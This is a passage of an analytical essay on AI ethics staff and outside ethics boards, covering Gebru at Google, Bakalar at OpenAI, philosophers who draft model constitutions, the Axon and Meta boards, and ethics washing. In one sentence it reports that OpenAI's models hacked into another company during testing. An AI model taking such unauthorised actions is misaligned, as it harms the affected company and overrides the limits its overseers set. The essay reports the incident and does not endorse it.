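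Nobody in the chatbot story lies or forbids anything, and each manager has a fairly good reason for what they do. The company also has no refusal on file that a journalist or regulator could ask about. If the first manager had had to accept or reject the study in writing before the launch, the ethicist would at least have had an answer, and the second manager would have inherited it. The ethicist would still have needed to say how much dependence is too much.

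Ethics staff have the most difficulty persuading companies to leave AI out of a feature altogether. They can't present this as an improvement to the product, since there would be no product to improve. Several people told Ali and colleagues about cases where they thought leaving AI out was the right answer.

An ethicist who keeps raising concerns takes a personal risk, because companies promote people for meeting launch dates and targets, not for delaying launches. One interviewee, Dave, had started the ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected to discover a serious problem around the time of a launch and then have to become a whistleblower with no protection. Ayesha, a Black woman, said that the people most committed to the work often came from groups that had suffered discrimination, so they were also the most exposed to the risk. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit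 Gebru as an example.

### Gebru and Google

In 2020 Gebru was technical co-lead of Google's ethical AI team and had co-written a paper about large language models. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* warned about the models' environmental impact, their biases, and the risk that readers would imagine a mind behind fluent text. That November, managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if Google couldn't meet her conditions she would work out a date to leave. Google replied in early December that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately.

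Gebru says that Google fired her and that she hadn't resigned. The article *when you talk about these systems as conscious* gives the same version. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, gave the company's side in an email to staff, writing that the paper reached internal reviewers a day before its deadline, though the rules required two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Google also objected to a message in which Gebru had urged colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they made no difference. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, answered publicly that reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive disclosures but never for the quality of the literature review.

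Whether Gebru resigned or Google fired her, the company decided if its own ethicist could publish criticism of a technology it was developing, and her job ended within days of her protest. She lacked protection on two of the six conditions, publication and removal. Dean may have been right that the paper left out relevant work, but a journal referee who finds such a gap asks the authors to fill it. The paper came out the following March anyway, and the dispute probably brought it many more readers.

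### Bakalar and OpenAI

Chloé Bakalar left OpenAI in July 2026 without a public announcement. She had been there for less than a year and had previously worked at Meta for six years, most recently as chief ethicist. According to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*, a person familiar with her role said that she was the company's only dedicated ethicist and that nobody was replacing her. Her work covered ethical approaches to developing models, how people interact with AI, and the debate over machine consciousness.

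OpenAI thanked Bakalar and said that "AI ethics doesn't live with one owner or team at OpenAI". It said several research teams bring ethical considerations into building the models. Bakalar declined to comment.

Neither Bakalar nor OpenAI has said that they disagreed about anything, though the timing of her departure could suggest a protest. OpenAI had recently admitted that its models had hacked into another company during testing, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had also just left. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* presented Bakalar as the latest in "a string of safety leaders" to go.

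OpenAI's reply is worth taking seriously, partly because Bakalar had said much the same. She told a recent conference that ethics was everyone's responsibility and that no AI developer should rely on a single person as its "moral centre". *OpenAI head of ethics Chloé Bakalar departs after brief tenure* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that in March she had also said a single corporation shouldn't make the rules for a technology that affects billions of people. An ethicist who sits with the team training a model may well notice more than one in a separate office.

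Still, Bakalar was arguing for more people to share the work, and her own job was to lead it. Every engineer at a bank is responsible for writing secure code, but the bank still employs a head of security. In the interviews, some product teams treated ethics as somebody else's problem even when the company had an ethics team, which suggests that teams may neglect ethics when everyone is responsible for it. Siva, who had never consulted his company's fairness team, defended this with almost the same argument OpenAI used, that each team looks after its own standards.

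OpenAI has at least twice disbanded a specialist team and spread its staff among other teams. In October, Fortune (2024) reported that the company was doing this with its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for much more capable AI. In early 2026 it did the same with the seven people on its mission alignment team, who promoted the company's stated aim of benefiting all of humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and had left the company by August. These moves could have brought expertise to the teams that build the models, but they also broke up groups that could have objected together and put their members under managers with other targets.

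In early August 2026, about a month after Bakalar left, OpenAI said it would slow the development of its next model, Astra, to strengthen internal security. So the company can restrain itself without a dedicated ethicist, at least on security and after an embarrassing incident. It is much harder to tell from outside whether it can do so over a feature that makes lonely people dependent. OpenAI could make its claim easier to believe by naming who can raise an ethical objection to a particular model and who has to answer it.

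### The philosophers hired in 2026

Other AI companies were meanwhile recruiting philosophers. Benjamin Sutherland, who reported on the trend for *The Economist*, said in NPR's *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* (2026) that he hadn't been able to get good figures. The philosopher Luciano Floridi described the departures from university departments as a "haemorrhaging". Leiter Reports' *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers* (2026) called this "obviously nonsense", since there are still far more people with philosophy doctorates than academic jobs. A *New York Times* count, relayed by the Ukrainian news site Internetua, found at least six philosophers at each of Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

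Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026) lists most of the known names. Anthropic has Amanda Askell, Joe Carlsmith, Ben Levinstein and Jackson Kernion, and Harvey Lederman announced in the summer that he was joining to work on "alignment and character". At Google DeepMind, Iason Gabriel leads a team on humanity, ethics and alignment, and his colleagues include Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Adam Bales, Arianna Manzini and Julia Haas. Lisa Miracchi Titus, who works on AI policy at Meta, had been a tenured professor at the University of Pennsylvania. The group is notable but small for companies of this size.

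Philosophers have long worked on AI. Cycorp, a company that spent decades trying to write common sense in formal logic, employed them as "ontological engineers". Others now do piecework. Samuel Elgin, who consults for AI firms, gives a model a moral dilemma, challenges the weak points in its argument, and writes up how well it reasoned. Nobody worries much about the independence of philosophers in these jobs, because the companies pay them to improve a product and don't present them as its judges.

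The senior hires are harder to classify. Akyol (2026) notes in *Thinkers Into Hinkers?* that much of their work is writing constitutions and principles, the documents that govern how a model behaves. Askell's team is responsible for the constitution Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. The version published in January 2026 explains why Claude should act in certain ways and what it should prioritize when its aims conflict.

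This work gives a philosopher real power. A sentence about when an assistant may keep something from a user can affect millions of conversations, and few academic articles have effects on that scale. Sutherland was referring to this work when he told NPR that philosophers hold "pretty senior positions" in these companies.

But deciding how a model should behave is a different job from judging whether the company should build it, sell it to an army, or release it this year. A philosopher could do the first job superbly without anyone asking for their opinion on the second. In the chatbot example, someone writing the chatbot's constitution could tell it to be honest with lonely users and encourage them to see their friends, but the product manager decides whether it messages them after two days' absence.

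Anthropic's constitution comes close to addressing the second question. It concedes, as few companies would about their own industry, that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably develop advanced AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. But the document is meant to shape Claude, and it doesn't give its drafters a say over when Anthropic trains the next model. They may have an informal say, but it would depend on the goodwill of the people who run the company, as the influence of ethicists did in biomedical research teams.

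Outsiders easily confuse the two jobs, and companies have little reason to correct the mistake. A minister who hears that a dozen philosophers work at AI companies may assume that somebody there is asking whether the next model should be built.

### The case for working inside

Philosophers who join a company can see what outsiders can't, including unreleased models and the choices that went into training them. They can also give advice early in a product's development. Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that their best experiences came when teams consulted them at the idea stage, because their suggestions could still change a product's direction.

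The other common argument is that someone worse would take the job. This is true of many jobs, and almost anyone in a harmful enterprise can use it as an excuse. Its strength depends on who the replacement would be. Internetua reports that the philosopher David Chalmers thinks demand for philosophers trained in AI now exceeds supply. If he's right, a company that loses a good one may have to accept someone less able or manage without. OpenAI apparently chose to manage without. The argument is fairly strong for someone drafting a model's constitution, because the company will train the model on some set of values whoever writes them. It is weaker for an ethicist whose advice nobody has to follow, because leaving that post empty might make little difference to the products and would look worse to the public.

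When Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character, he wrote that the technology such companies are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic might play an important part in the disaster. Someone already captured by the company would probably not have published that. But he was only just joining, and a better test of his independence would be whether he could publish something similar after five years there.

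### The case against

Critics of these jobs make three charges. The bluntest is that a philosopher who helps a harmful business is complicit in what it does, however good the advice. Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026) calls the history of professional philosophy largely a history of "sell-outs" who used their skill in argument to defend the rich and powerful, citing Kant's defense of slavery as one example. This history is a poor guide to judging company jobs. Kant taught at a university for most of his life, so a university post evidently doesn't prevent the fault. And whether someone at Anthropic or DeepMind is complicit depends on whether the company is doing wrong, which the two sides dispute.

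The second charge is ethics washing, the suspicion that companies hire philosophers to look responsible to regulators. *The Economist*'s article mentions it, according to another Internetua report. Even a sincere philosopher can make a company look more responsible than it is, and disclosing the salary, as requested in the open letter to philosophy journals, wouldn't change that. The philosopher can reduce the problem by saying in public what the job doesn't cover. A statement such as "I work on how the model talks to people, and I have no role in deciding whether to release it" would be useful to a legislator, and a company with nothing to hide could allow it.

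Akyol's charge, the third, is the most interesting because it doesn't depend on money. Akyol distinguishes a thinker, who asks whether a framework is justified, from a "hinker", who helps to carry it out more efficiently. Akyol argues that institutions are more likely to reward hinkers, so that questions become metrics and moral reflection becomes process management. Akyol calls this a risk assessment, not an accusation against any of the philosophers in these companies.

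Akyol's argument is persuasive as a risk assessment, since Ahlawat and colleagues had already found a similar pattern among earlier ethics staff, who learned to raise the concerns that fitted the business. It is less convincing about constitutions, because whoever drafts one has to decide which values a model should have and what it should do when they clash, and those are open philosophical questions. The pressure to fit the business is more likely to affect questions that nobody is assigned to work on, such as whether the company should be in a race at all.

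Akyol describes a proposal by Floridi that philosophers work at a company and a university at the same time, provided they keep their university chair and the right to publish and dissent. Lederman's arrangement is slightly similar, since he plans to keep teaching at New York University. Akyol objects that daily work at a company can change what thinking means even for a professor with a secure chair. That is true, and the six conditions have the same weakness against cultural capture. But Floridi's proposal would make it easier for philosophers to leave the company.

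### Leaving and speaking up

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that customers, employees or citizens who think an organization is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Managers listen more closely to complaints from people who might leave. But the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, so the organization loses its best critics.

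A philosopher's threat to leave is more credible if they have a university chair to return to than if they have given up tenure or hold shares that will be worth more next year. The threat can also fail, as it did when Google treated Gebru's conditions for staying as a resignation. It works best when the company wants to keep the person, and a company in a hurry may not mind losing its ethicist.

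Hirschman also saw why people stay too long. If an organization can harm everyone, leaving it doesn't protect the person who leaves, and the more dangerous it becomes, the stronger the argument for staying to prevent the worst. An employee who believes AI could kill everybody can use this argument to justify staying no matter how dangerous the company becomes. To guard against this, the employee could write down in advance what would make them resign and give the list to a friend outside the company.

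Hirschman's example was the American government during the Vietnam War. Officials who doubted the war stayed in their posts and voiced their doubts. President Lyndon Johnson is said to have greeted one of them as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Their colleagues could feel that they had heard the opposing case, and because they always knew what the doubters would say, they could discount it beforehand. A company ethicist who gets ten minutes at a monthly meeting could easily end up in the same role.

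Some staff leave so they can speak more freely. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, left in 2024 partly because he wanted more freedom to publish. Fortune noted that research had caused trouble at OpenAI before, when chief executive Sam Altman berated Helen Toner, a board member, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticized the company.

When an ethicist leaves a company without publicly explaining why, outsiders learn very little. Hirschman observed that managers who lose a customer learn that something is wrong but not what. The public learned even less from Bakalar's departure, because it can't tell whether anything was wrong.

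## Do outside ethics boards do better than staff?

Outside ethics boards do better than staff at telling the public what they concluded. When nine outside advisers to Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, resigned in June 2022, they published a joint letter explaining why. Few employees who leave an AI company can do that. But outside boards are often no better than staff at stopping a product the chief executive wants, because the company usually chooses the members, decides what they see, and can close the board or bypass it.

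The table compares four boards that could only advise with Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company about individual posts.

| Board | Who chose the members | What they saw | What they published | Did the company have to answer? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council, 2019 | Google | Nothing, as it never met | Nothing | No | Google dissolved it after nine days |
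| DeepMind Health's reviewers, 2016–18 | DeepMind | The unit's work, with money for outside checks | Annual reports | No binding duty | Google absorbed the unit |
| Axon's AI ethics board, 2018–22 | Axon | Products and early ideas | Public reports | It had to consult the board but not obey it | Nine of twelve members resigned |
| OpenAI's well-being council, from 2025 | OpenAI | Briefings and meetings with product teams | OpenAI describes its advice | No | Still advising in May 2026 |
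| Meta's Oversight Board, from 2020 | Meta and the first co-chairs, then the board with Meta | Case files and Meta's answers to questions | Decisions with reasons | Yes | Still working in 2026 |

### Google's eight members

Google's council was to have eight members, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James, mainly over her opposition to legal protections for transgender people. Others objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew within days. Google then said the council couldn't work as intended and closed it before its first meeting.

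Google had a fair reason to want a conservative on a council about technology that nearly everyone uses, and the employees had a fair objection, since transgender people were among those a biased system might harm. But Google had chosen all eight members privately, so the argument about who belonged on the council began only after the announcement. An open call for nominations would have started that argument earlier, although James might have been just as unacceptable to the petitioners. The council's collapse is evidence only about how members are appointed, because they never gave Google any advice to follow or ignore.

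### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind Health, part of Google's London AI laboratory, built Streams, an app that warns hospital doctors when a patient may have an acute kidney injury. The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients for the project. In 2016, after the trust had begun sharing them, DeepMind appointed nine independent reviewers under Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament.

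The reviewers could examine the unit's work, pay specialists to check it, and publish an annual report. For their first report, in July 2017, they commissioned a security test of DeepMind's software, which found only minor weaknesses. They also criticized the original agreement with the hospital as unclear. In the same week, Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the trust had broken the law in how it shared the records, a breach the reviewers had arrived too late to prevent.

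In its second report, in June 2018, the panel asked what would happen to DeepMind's promises if Alphabet, its parent company, gave it new instructions or if DeepMind's managers left. DeepMind had promised, for example, not to link patients' records to Google's products. Five months after the report, Google announced that the Streams team would move into Google. DeepMind said the panel had suited a British unit but probably wouldn't suit an international one, and the panel ended.

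The hospitals still controlled the records and had to agree to the transfer, so it didn't by itself break DeepMind's promise. But the reviewers lost their role just when the danger they had described became real, and Google didn't have to dismiss them or dispute anything they had written. The hospitals could have protected the panel by requiring in their contracts that anyone who ran Streams keep independent reviewers.

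### Axon's board and the Taser drone

Axon also makes most of the body cameras that American police wear. Its twelve-member board included academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers. The chair, law professor Barry Friedman, recalls in The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school* that the members were a little skeptical of the company's invitation.

Axon's AI ethics board had considerable influence for about four years. In 2019 Axon followed the board's advice and kept facial recognition off its cameras. Axon also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media and supported legislation on license plate readers, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). Ethics staff inside AI companies had found it hardest to persuade managers to leave a feature out, and Axon's board persuaded the company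 to do this at least once.

The members spent more than a year on Project ION, a proposal for drones that could fire a Taser where an officer would otherwise have to use a gun. The police members described shootings in which such a weapon might have saved a life. Other members worried that officers would use force more readily from a distance, and that standards varied too much across the country's 18,000 police agencies for safeguards to be reliable. The board worked out how to run a limited trial responsibly, then voted 8 to 4 against holding one. Friedman says the board never had a chance to explain its reasons to Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive.

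Within weeks, gunmen carried out mass shootings at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2, 2022, Smith announced a much larger plan to place Taser drones in schools and other public buildings and link them to live surveillance cameras. The board had never considered this use. In *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Friedman told The Markup that he had begged Smith to consult the board first, as its operating principles required.

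Nine members resigned four days later. They wrote that they had always known they were only advisers and had seen Axon reject their advice before. One of the nine, the community organizer Mecole Jordan-McBride, had voted for the limited trial, so the resignations were about more than the vote. The members had voted on a small, cautious version of the idea, and Axon then announced a much larger one without asking them.

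In his defense, Smith told the Associated Press that the public needed to discuss the idea as part of the debate on school safety (quoted in MPR News, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, 2022). That is a good reason to publish a proposal, but it doesn't explain why he couldn't show it to twelve advisers first.

### What the resignations achieved

Axon halted the project on the day the nine board members resigned (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*). The board's vote had not stopped it. Publicity probably made the difference, since Axon sells to police departments that answer to elected officials and has reason to worry about appearing reckless.

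The halt was temporary. In January 2023 Smith presented new drone technology and partnerships at a company conference, though Axon described Taser drones in schools as a long way off. That July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian company whose drones can distract people with a bang as loud as a rifle shot. Axon argued to its shareholders that remotely operated Tasers could replace guns in many fatal police shootings, and estimated that a drone could have been used in 57% of them. It didn't share the analysis when The Markup asked about it. By then it still hadn't shipped a Taser drone to anyone.

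Resigning also ended the members' access to Axon's plans, so they could not examine its next product. In September 2022 the company introduced a new advisory council, led by one of its own executive vice presidents, to look at "a limited number of products per year". A year later The Markup found no public reports from the council on Axon's website, and the old board's reports were apparently no longer there either. The former members could still publish what they already knew, and in January 2023 they released a long report on the drones.

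In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras with facial recognition, using a watch list of about 7,000 people. In an Associated Press report in the Sentinel Colorado, Smith calls the trial "early-stage field research" and says the technology has become significantly more accurate. The trial doesn't necessarily go against the board's 2019 advice, because the board had objected that facial recognition wasn't reliable enough. But Axon admits that distance, lighting and angle can still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. Friedman wants the company to disclose its evaluations. The old board would have been well placed to ask for them before the trial and tell the public whether they were convincing.

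Other overseers did look at the Edmonton trial. According to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*, the city's police commission reviewed it beforehand and did not object. Alberta's privacy regulator warned that it had not approved the trial, and the police replied that they had needed only to submit an assessment, not to get its approval.

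Axon's drone business is now much larger than it was in 2022. In November 2026, Axon agreed to a $1.2 billion deal to become the exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in the United States and Canada (Roebuck, 2026, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*). Axon promotes these drones as a way to respond to urgent calls faster, which is a different purpose from firing Tasers.

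Mass resignation is therefore a strong sanction, but a board can use it only once. The Axon resignations delayed the company's plan, drew attention to it, and stopped Axon from citing those nine people in support of its drones. They also left the company free to choose advisers who were less likely to object publicly. A board might get more from the threat of resigning if it told the company in advance, in writing, what would make its members leave. Axon's board could have listed the announcement of a new weapon without consultation, and Smith would then have known before he made his announcement that it would lead members to resign.

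### OpenAI's council and adult mode

In 2025, amid public concern about how ChatGPT treated users in distress, OpenAI began gathering a council of experts on mental health, young people and technology. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI says the council will advise on products, research and policy, but that the company "remains accountable for the choices we make". This means OpenAI has no obligation to follow the council's advice.

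OpenAI introduced the members of its wellbeing council on October 14, 2025. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* named eight, mostly university researchers in psychology, psychiatry and related fields. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) later listed six, without explaining why Sara Johansen and Andrew Przybylski were absent. Members can leave for ordinary reasons, but outsiders would not have to guess if boards published their membership changes.

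Some of the council's advice affected ChatGPT. Members helped OpenAI decide which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. OpenAI says their comments made the messages sound more caring. They also advised on a feature, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), that lets an adult user nominate a friend or relative. The company alerts that person if its systems and then its human reviewers conclude that the user may be in serious danger of self-harm. In the announcement, council member Munmun De Choudhury praises the feature.

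All of this advice helped OpenAI do something it already wanted to do. Sexual content was a harder test. Hours after the company introduced the council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026, and the members unanimously opposed it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They thought users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would find ways to use the mode. One member warned of a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT.

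OpenAI had already told the council that it meant to go ahead. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* notes that the company planned to restrict the feature to text. It also planned to estimate users' ages with software, but at one point the software mistook about 12% of minors for adults. OpenAI had around 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate could have given about 12 million of them access.

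OpenAI postponed adult mode in early March and shelved it indefinitely later that month. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on the *Financial Times*, describes several causes besides the council. Engineers had trouble filtering out illegal material, and some employees doubted that the feature served the company's mission. OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths. Investors may have been decisive, because some saw little profit in the feature and a large risk to the company's reputation. Adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

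The council's objection may have strengthened the case that employees and investors were making. In January, though, OpenAI continued with the plan after the council objected. OpenAI had also asked for the council's opinion three months after Altman's public announcement, when agreeing with the council would have meant an embarrassing retreat. OpenAI published De Choudhury's praise for Trusted Contact, but the public learned about the council's objection from a newspaper. If a company controls what its board publishes, even accurate quotations can mislead readers about the board's views, which makes it easier for critics to call the board a façade.

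### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave its Oversight Board much stronger protection. In 2019 the company put $130 million into an irrevocable trust that pays the board's members and staff, and in 2022 it promised another $150 million. Under the board's charter, members serve three-year terms, and the trustees can remove them for breaking a code of conduct but not for how they decide cases. Meta chose the first four co-chairs, who then helped choose the other members.

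Users who disagree with Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up can appeal to the board. The board received around 400,000 appeals in 2023 and decided just over fifty cases, so it chooses ones that raise wider questions. Meta must carry out the board's decision on a post unless that would break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta can reject but must respond to publicly, normally within 60 days.

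A case from Cambodia shows the difference between the Oversight Board's binding decisions and its non-binding recommendations. In January 2023 the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence in a speech streamed on Facebook, and Meta left the video up because it considered it newsworthy. The board overturned that decision in June and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video, as it was required to, but declined to suspend the accounts.

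Meta's record is still good by the standards of advisory boards. The board reported in December 2025 that the company had consistently followed its decisions on content and had implemented about 75% of its more than 300 recommendations. The 75% figure is the board's own count, and it gives a small wording change the same weight as one that costs Meta money. None of the other four boards has a comparable figure, because none had a rule that made the company answer each recommendation.

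Even so, the board has no say over many of Meta's largest decisions. In January 2025 the company ended its fact-checking program in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. The board later criticized Meta for announcing the changes hastily and outside its usual procedure. Although it was well funded and had binding powers, the board also depended on Meta for information. In 2021 it complained that the company hadn't been fully forthcoming about a system that gave prominent users special treatment.

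Funding also limits the board. Meta can't take back what it has put into the trust, but it decides whether to add more. The board cut some of its staff in 2024, but in January 2026 it accepted its first case about Meta's permanent ban of a user's account. An AI company that copied this model could let a board overrule its decisions about particular users or conversations, but the board would need a much wider remit to delay a feature like adult mode.

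### Too little, too late?

Defenders of in-house ethicists can argue that outsiders learn too little about a product, too late, to give useful advice. Several of these cases support that argument. Google's council would have met only four times a year, DeepMind's reviewers arrived after the hospital had shared its records, and OpenAI's council heard about adult mode after the public did. Geron's ethics board had similar trouble with stem cells.

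Axon's board is the best example of outsiders being consulted early. Its members wrote that they had an "unparalleled view" of what police technology companies were thinking of producing. They were able to study the drone for more than a year before there was a product because Axon brought them the idea early. Staff often hear about products late too, as ethicists complained in the interview studies. The timing depends on when the company decides to ask, and it can ask an outsider as early as an employee.

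Outside advisers have less to lose than employees, who have a reason to be lenient. The nine who left Axon had other careers, and nobody could hold back their promotions or shares. Having less to lose probably also made it easier for OpenAI's advisers to unanimously oppose a feature that the chief executive had announced in public. But outsiders face pressure too. Friedman said that people outside the company often attacked board members for working with Axon at all, and that after the resignations, people in civil liberties and racial justice groups congratulated him on leaving. An adviser who cares about those groups has a reason to be harsh on the company.

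A company also loses less when an outsider leaves. Somebody has to take over unfinished work if the only ethicist on a product team quits, but engineers may not notice for some time that a council that met four times a year is gone.

OpenAI is trying another way to give assessors inside access while they work for other employers. In November 2026 it described a pilot in which four research organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure site at the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest, observing cooling-off periods and publishing results. These organizations mostly test how a model behaves, which is easier to check than whether a product is a good idea. If the pilot works, companies will find it hard to argue that secrecy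 prevents them from giving their ethics boards similar access.

### Checking the proposals for better boards

Researchers have published designs for such boards. In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), Schuett, Reuel and Carlier identify five design choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether those decisions bind the company, and its resources. They don't think one design suits every company. *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* (Sandler, Basl and Tiell, 2019) focuses on committees that combine technical, legal and ethical expertise.

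A board's responsibilities could include advising on the release of new models and serving as a contact for whistleblowers. Axon's experience suggests that the list should also include when the company must consult the board and what happens if it doesn't. Axon had promised to consult its board but faced no automatic penalty for failing to do so. A rule letting the board immediately publish its own statement whenever the company bypasses it would take little effort to adopt and would give members an option short of resigning.

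An ethics board can be internal, such as a committee of the company's directors, or external, such as a separate body with a contract or a trust. The experience of DeepMind's reviewers supports using a separate body, because a corporate reorganization was enough to end their work. Meta's trust has lasted longer. Neither structure requires a company to renew funding when it runs out.

Requiring mixed expertise is sensible, but it wouldn't have saved Google's council, which had a technologist, a philosopher and a former diplomat. The dispute there was over values and who had the right to choose. Axon's mixed board worked better. Its police members could explain why an officer might want the drone, its civil liberties lawyers could explain how departments might abuse it, and both groups had a year to argue before voting.

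Binding decisions would have made the clearest difference at Axon, where the board's vote against a small trial would also have stopped the larger plan. They are also what a company is least likely to accept. One reasonable objection is that twelve unelected advisers could be wrong about a weapon that saves lives, and Axon's vote was fairly close. A power to delay would be easier to defend. Smith announced the school drones less than ten days after the Uvalde shooting. A compulsory sixty-day wait, ending with a written answer to the board, would have left the final choice with him but given everyone time to calm down.

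Resources, one of the five choices, affected what several boards could do. DeepMind's reviewers could pay for a security test instead of accepting the company's word. Axon's board had help from lawyers at the Policing Project, part of New York University's law school. Because those lawyers didn't work for Axon, they could keep working with the former members after June 2022 and help them finish the drone report.

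## How can an outsider recognize ethics washing?

An outsider can seldom prove ethics washing, but doing so is easier when the accusation is specific. The term can mean that a company set out to deceive people, that its ethics work changed nothing, or that the work held off regulation. Each claim needs different evidence, and outsiders usually have the least evidence about intentions.

### Where the term came from

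Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits the term "ethics washing" to Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference in Cambridge in May 2018. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", the practice of exaggerating one's care for the environment.

Wagner was as worried about governments as about companies. He thought governments unable or unwilling to regulate technology were choosing ethics as the easy option. His main example was the European Commission's plan to base ethics guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. People can go to court over a fundamental right but not over a guideline, so Wagner asked why the Commission didn't simply call on companies to respect the rights. The Commission had also threatened stricter rules without saying what would trigger them. Wagner pointed out that the guidelines might become binding only after companies had violated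 them often and publicly.

He proposed six minimum criteria for taking an ethics initiative seriously:

- It involves everyone with a stake in the technology, early and regularly.
- It provides for independent oversight from outside.
- It shows how and why it reached its decisions.
- It has a stable list of standards and can justify choosing those values over others.
- It doesn't use ethics as a substitute for fundamental or human rights.
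- It explains how its commitments relate to existing law, and what happens when the two conflict.

An outsider can check the list of standards and the statement about the law in an afternoon, but will find it much harder to learn whether a company listened to the people it consulted.

### An insider's account

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, served on the group of 52 experts that wrote the Commission's guidelines. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that 23 of the members came from companies and only four were experts in ethics. Metzinger and a colleague from the retailer Zalando had the job of defining "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, they proposed a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, and the automatic identification of people by their faces.

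Industry members pressed the group to delete the term "red lines", and it did. The final text, published in April 2019, described "tensions" between principles that companies should weigh. Metzinger (2019) had already told an audience at the European Parliament that the guidelines were "strongly industry-dominated". In an op-ed excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called them a compromise he wasn't proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject. He told university leaders at a conference in Paris that ethics washing meant cultivating ethical debates to delay or avoid regulation, Times Higher Education reported.

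Ursula Pachl, who represented a European consumer organization on the group, also thought industry had too much weight in it. But industry wasn't responsible for every deletion. A passage on the long-term risks of AI disappeared after two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if it stayed. The published guidelines mention the disagreement about these risks in a footnote, but not the threats to withdraw or the pressure from industry members to remove the red lines.

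The best evidence of delay is that the group, which was also supposed to recommend laws, stopped discussing them in November 2018 because members feared the ethics guidelines would be late. This suited companies that didn't want new laws, though an overloaded committee might have done the same without pressure from them. The EU later passed its Artificial Intelligence Act, which bans some uses of AI, including certain kinds of social scoring. So the guidelines didn't prevent regulation, but nobody knows how much sooner it would have come without them.

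### Ethics bashing

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, argues that critics of ethics washing can make the opposite mistake, which she calls "ethics bashing". They may come to treat all ethics as public relations, as a rival to law and politics, or as an ivory-tower distraction.

She objects that critics need moral arguments too. In a longer version, published in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), she uses surveillance as an example. Someone who objects to surveillance because it leads to discrimination may be satisfied with safeguards against discrimination, while someone who thinks surveillance denies people respect may want to ban it. A critic who says only that we need "law, not ethics" hasn't decided which law to pass. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, adds that criticism of AI can hide our own responsibility for the values these systems embody.

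Bietti was defending moral philosophy, but she considers most company ethics programs a façade. She argues that they seldom change what a company does, that ethical thinking loses much of its worth when the thinker can't question what the employer wants, and that even useful ethics work can mislead the public into accepting a practice that is still in dispute. She notes that IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in June 2020 because of political pressure after the killing of George Floyd, not because of its internal ethics process.

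The IBM case supports her first reason, but a year earlier Axon's board had persuaded that company to keep facial recognition off its cameras. Dismissing every company program would ignore exceptions like this and remove an incentive for companies to do the work properly.

### Three versions of the charge

| Version | What a critic has to show | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to deceive | Managers knew the ethics work was for show | Internal messages, testimony from people who were present |
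| Lack of effect | The company would have made the same decisions without it | Products changed or delayed, written objections and the replies |
| Displacement of regulation | The ethics work delayed, weakened or replaced a law | Successive drafts, lobbying records, dates |

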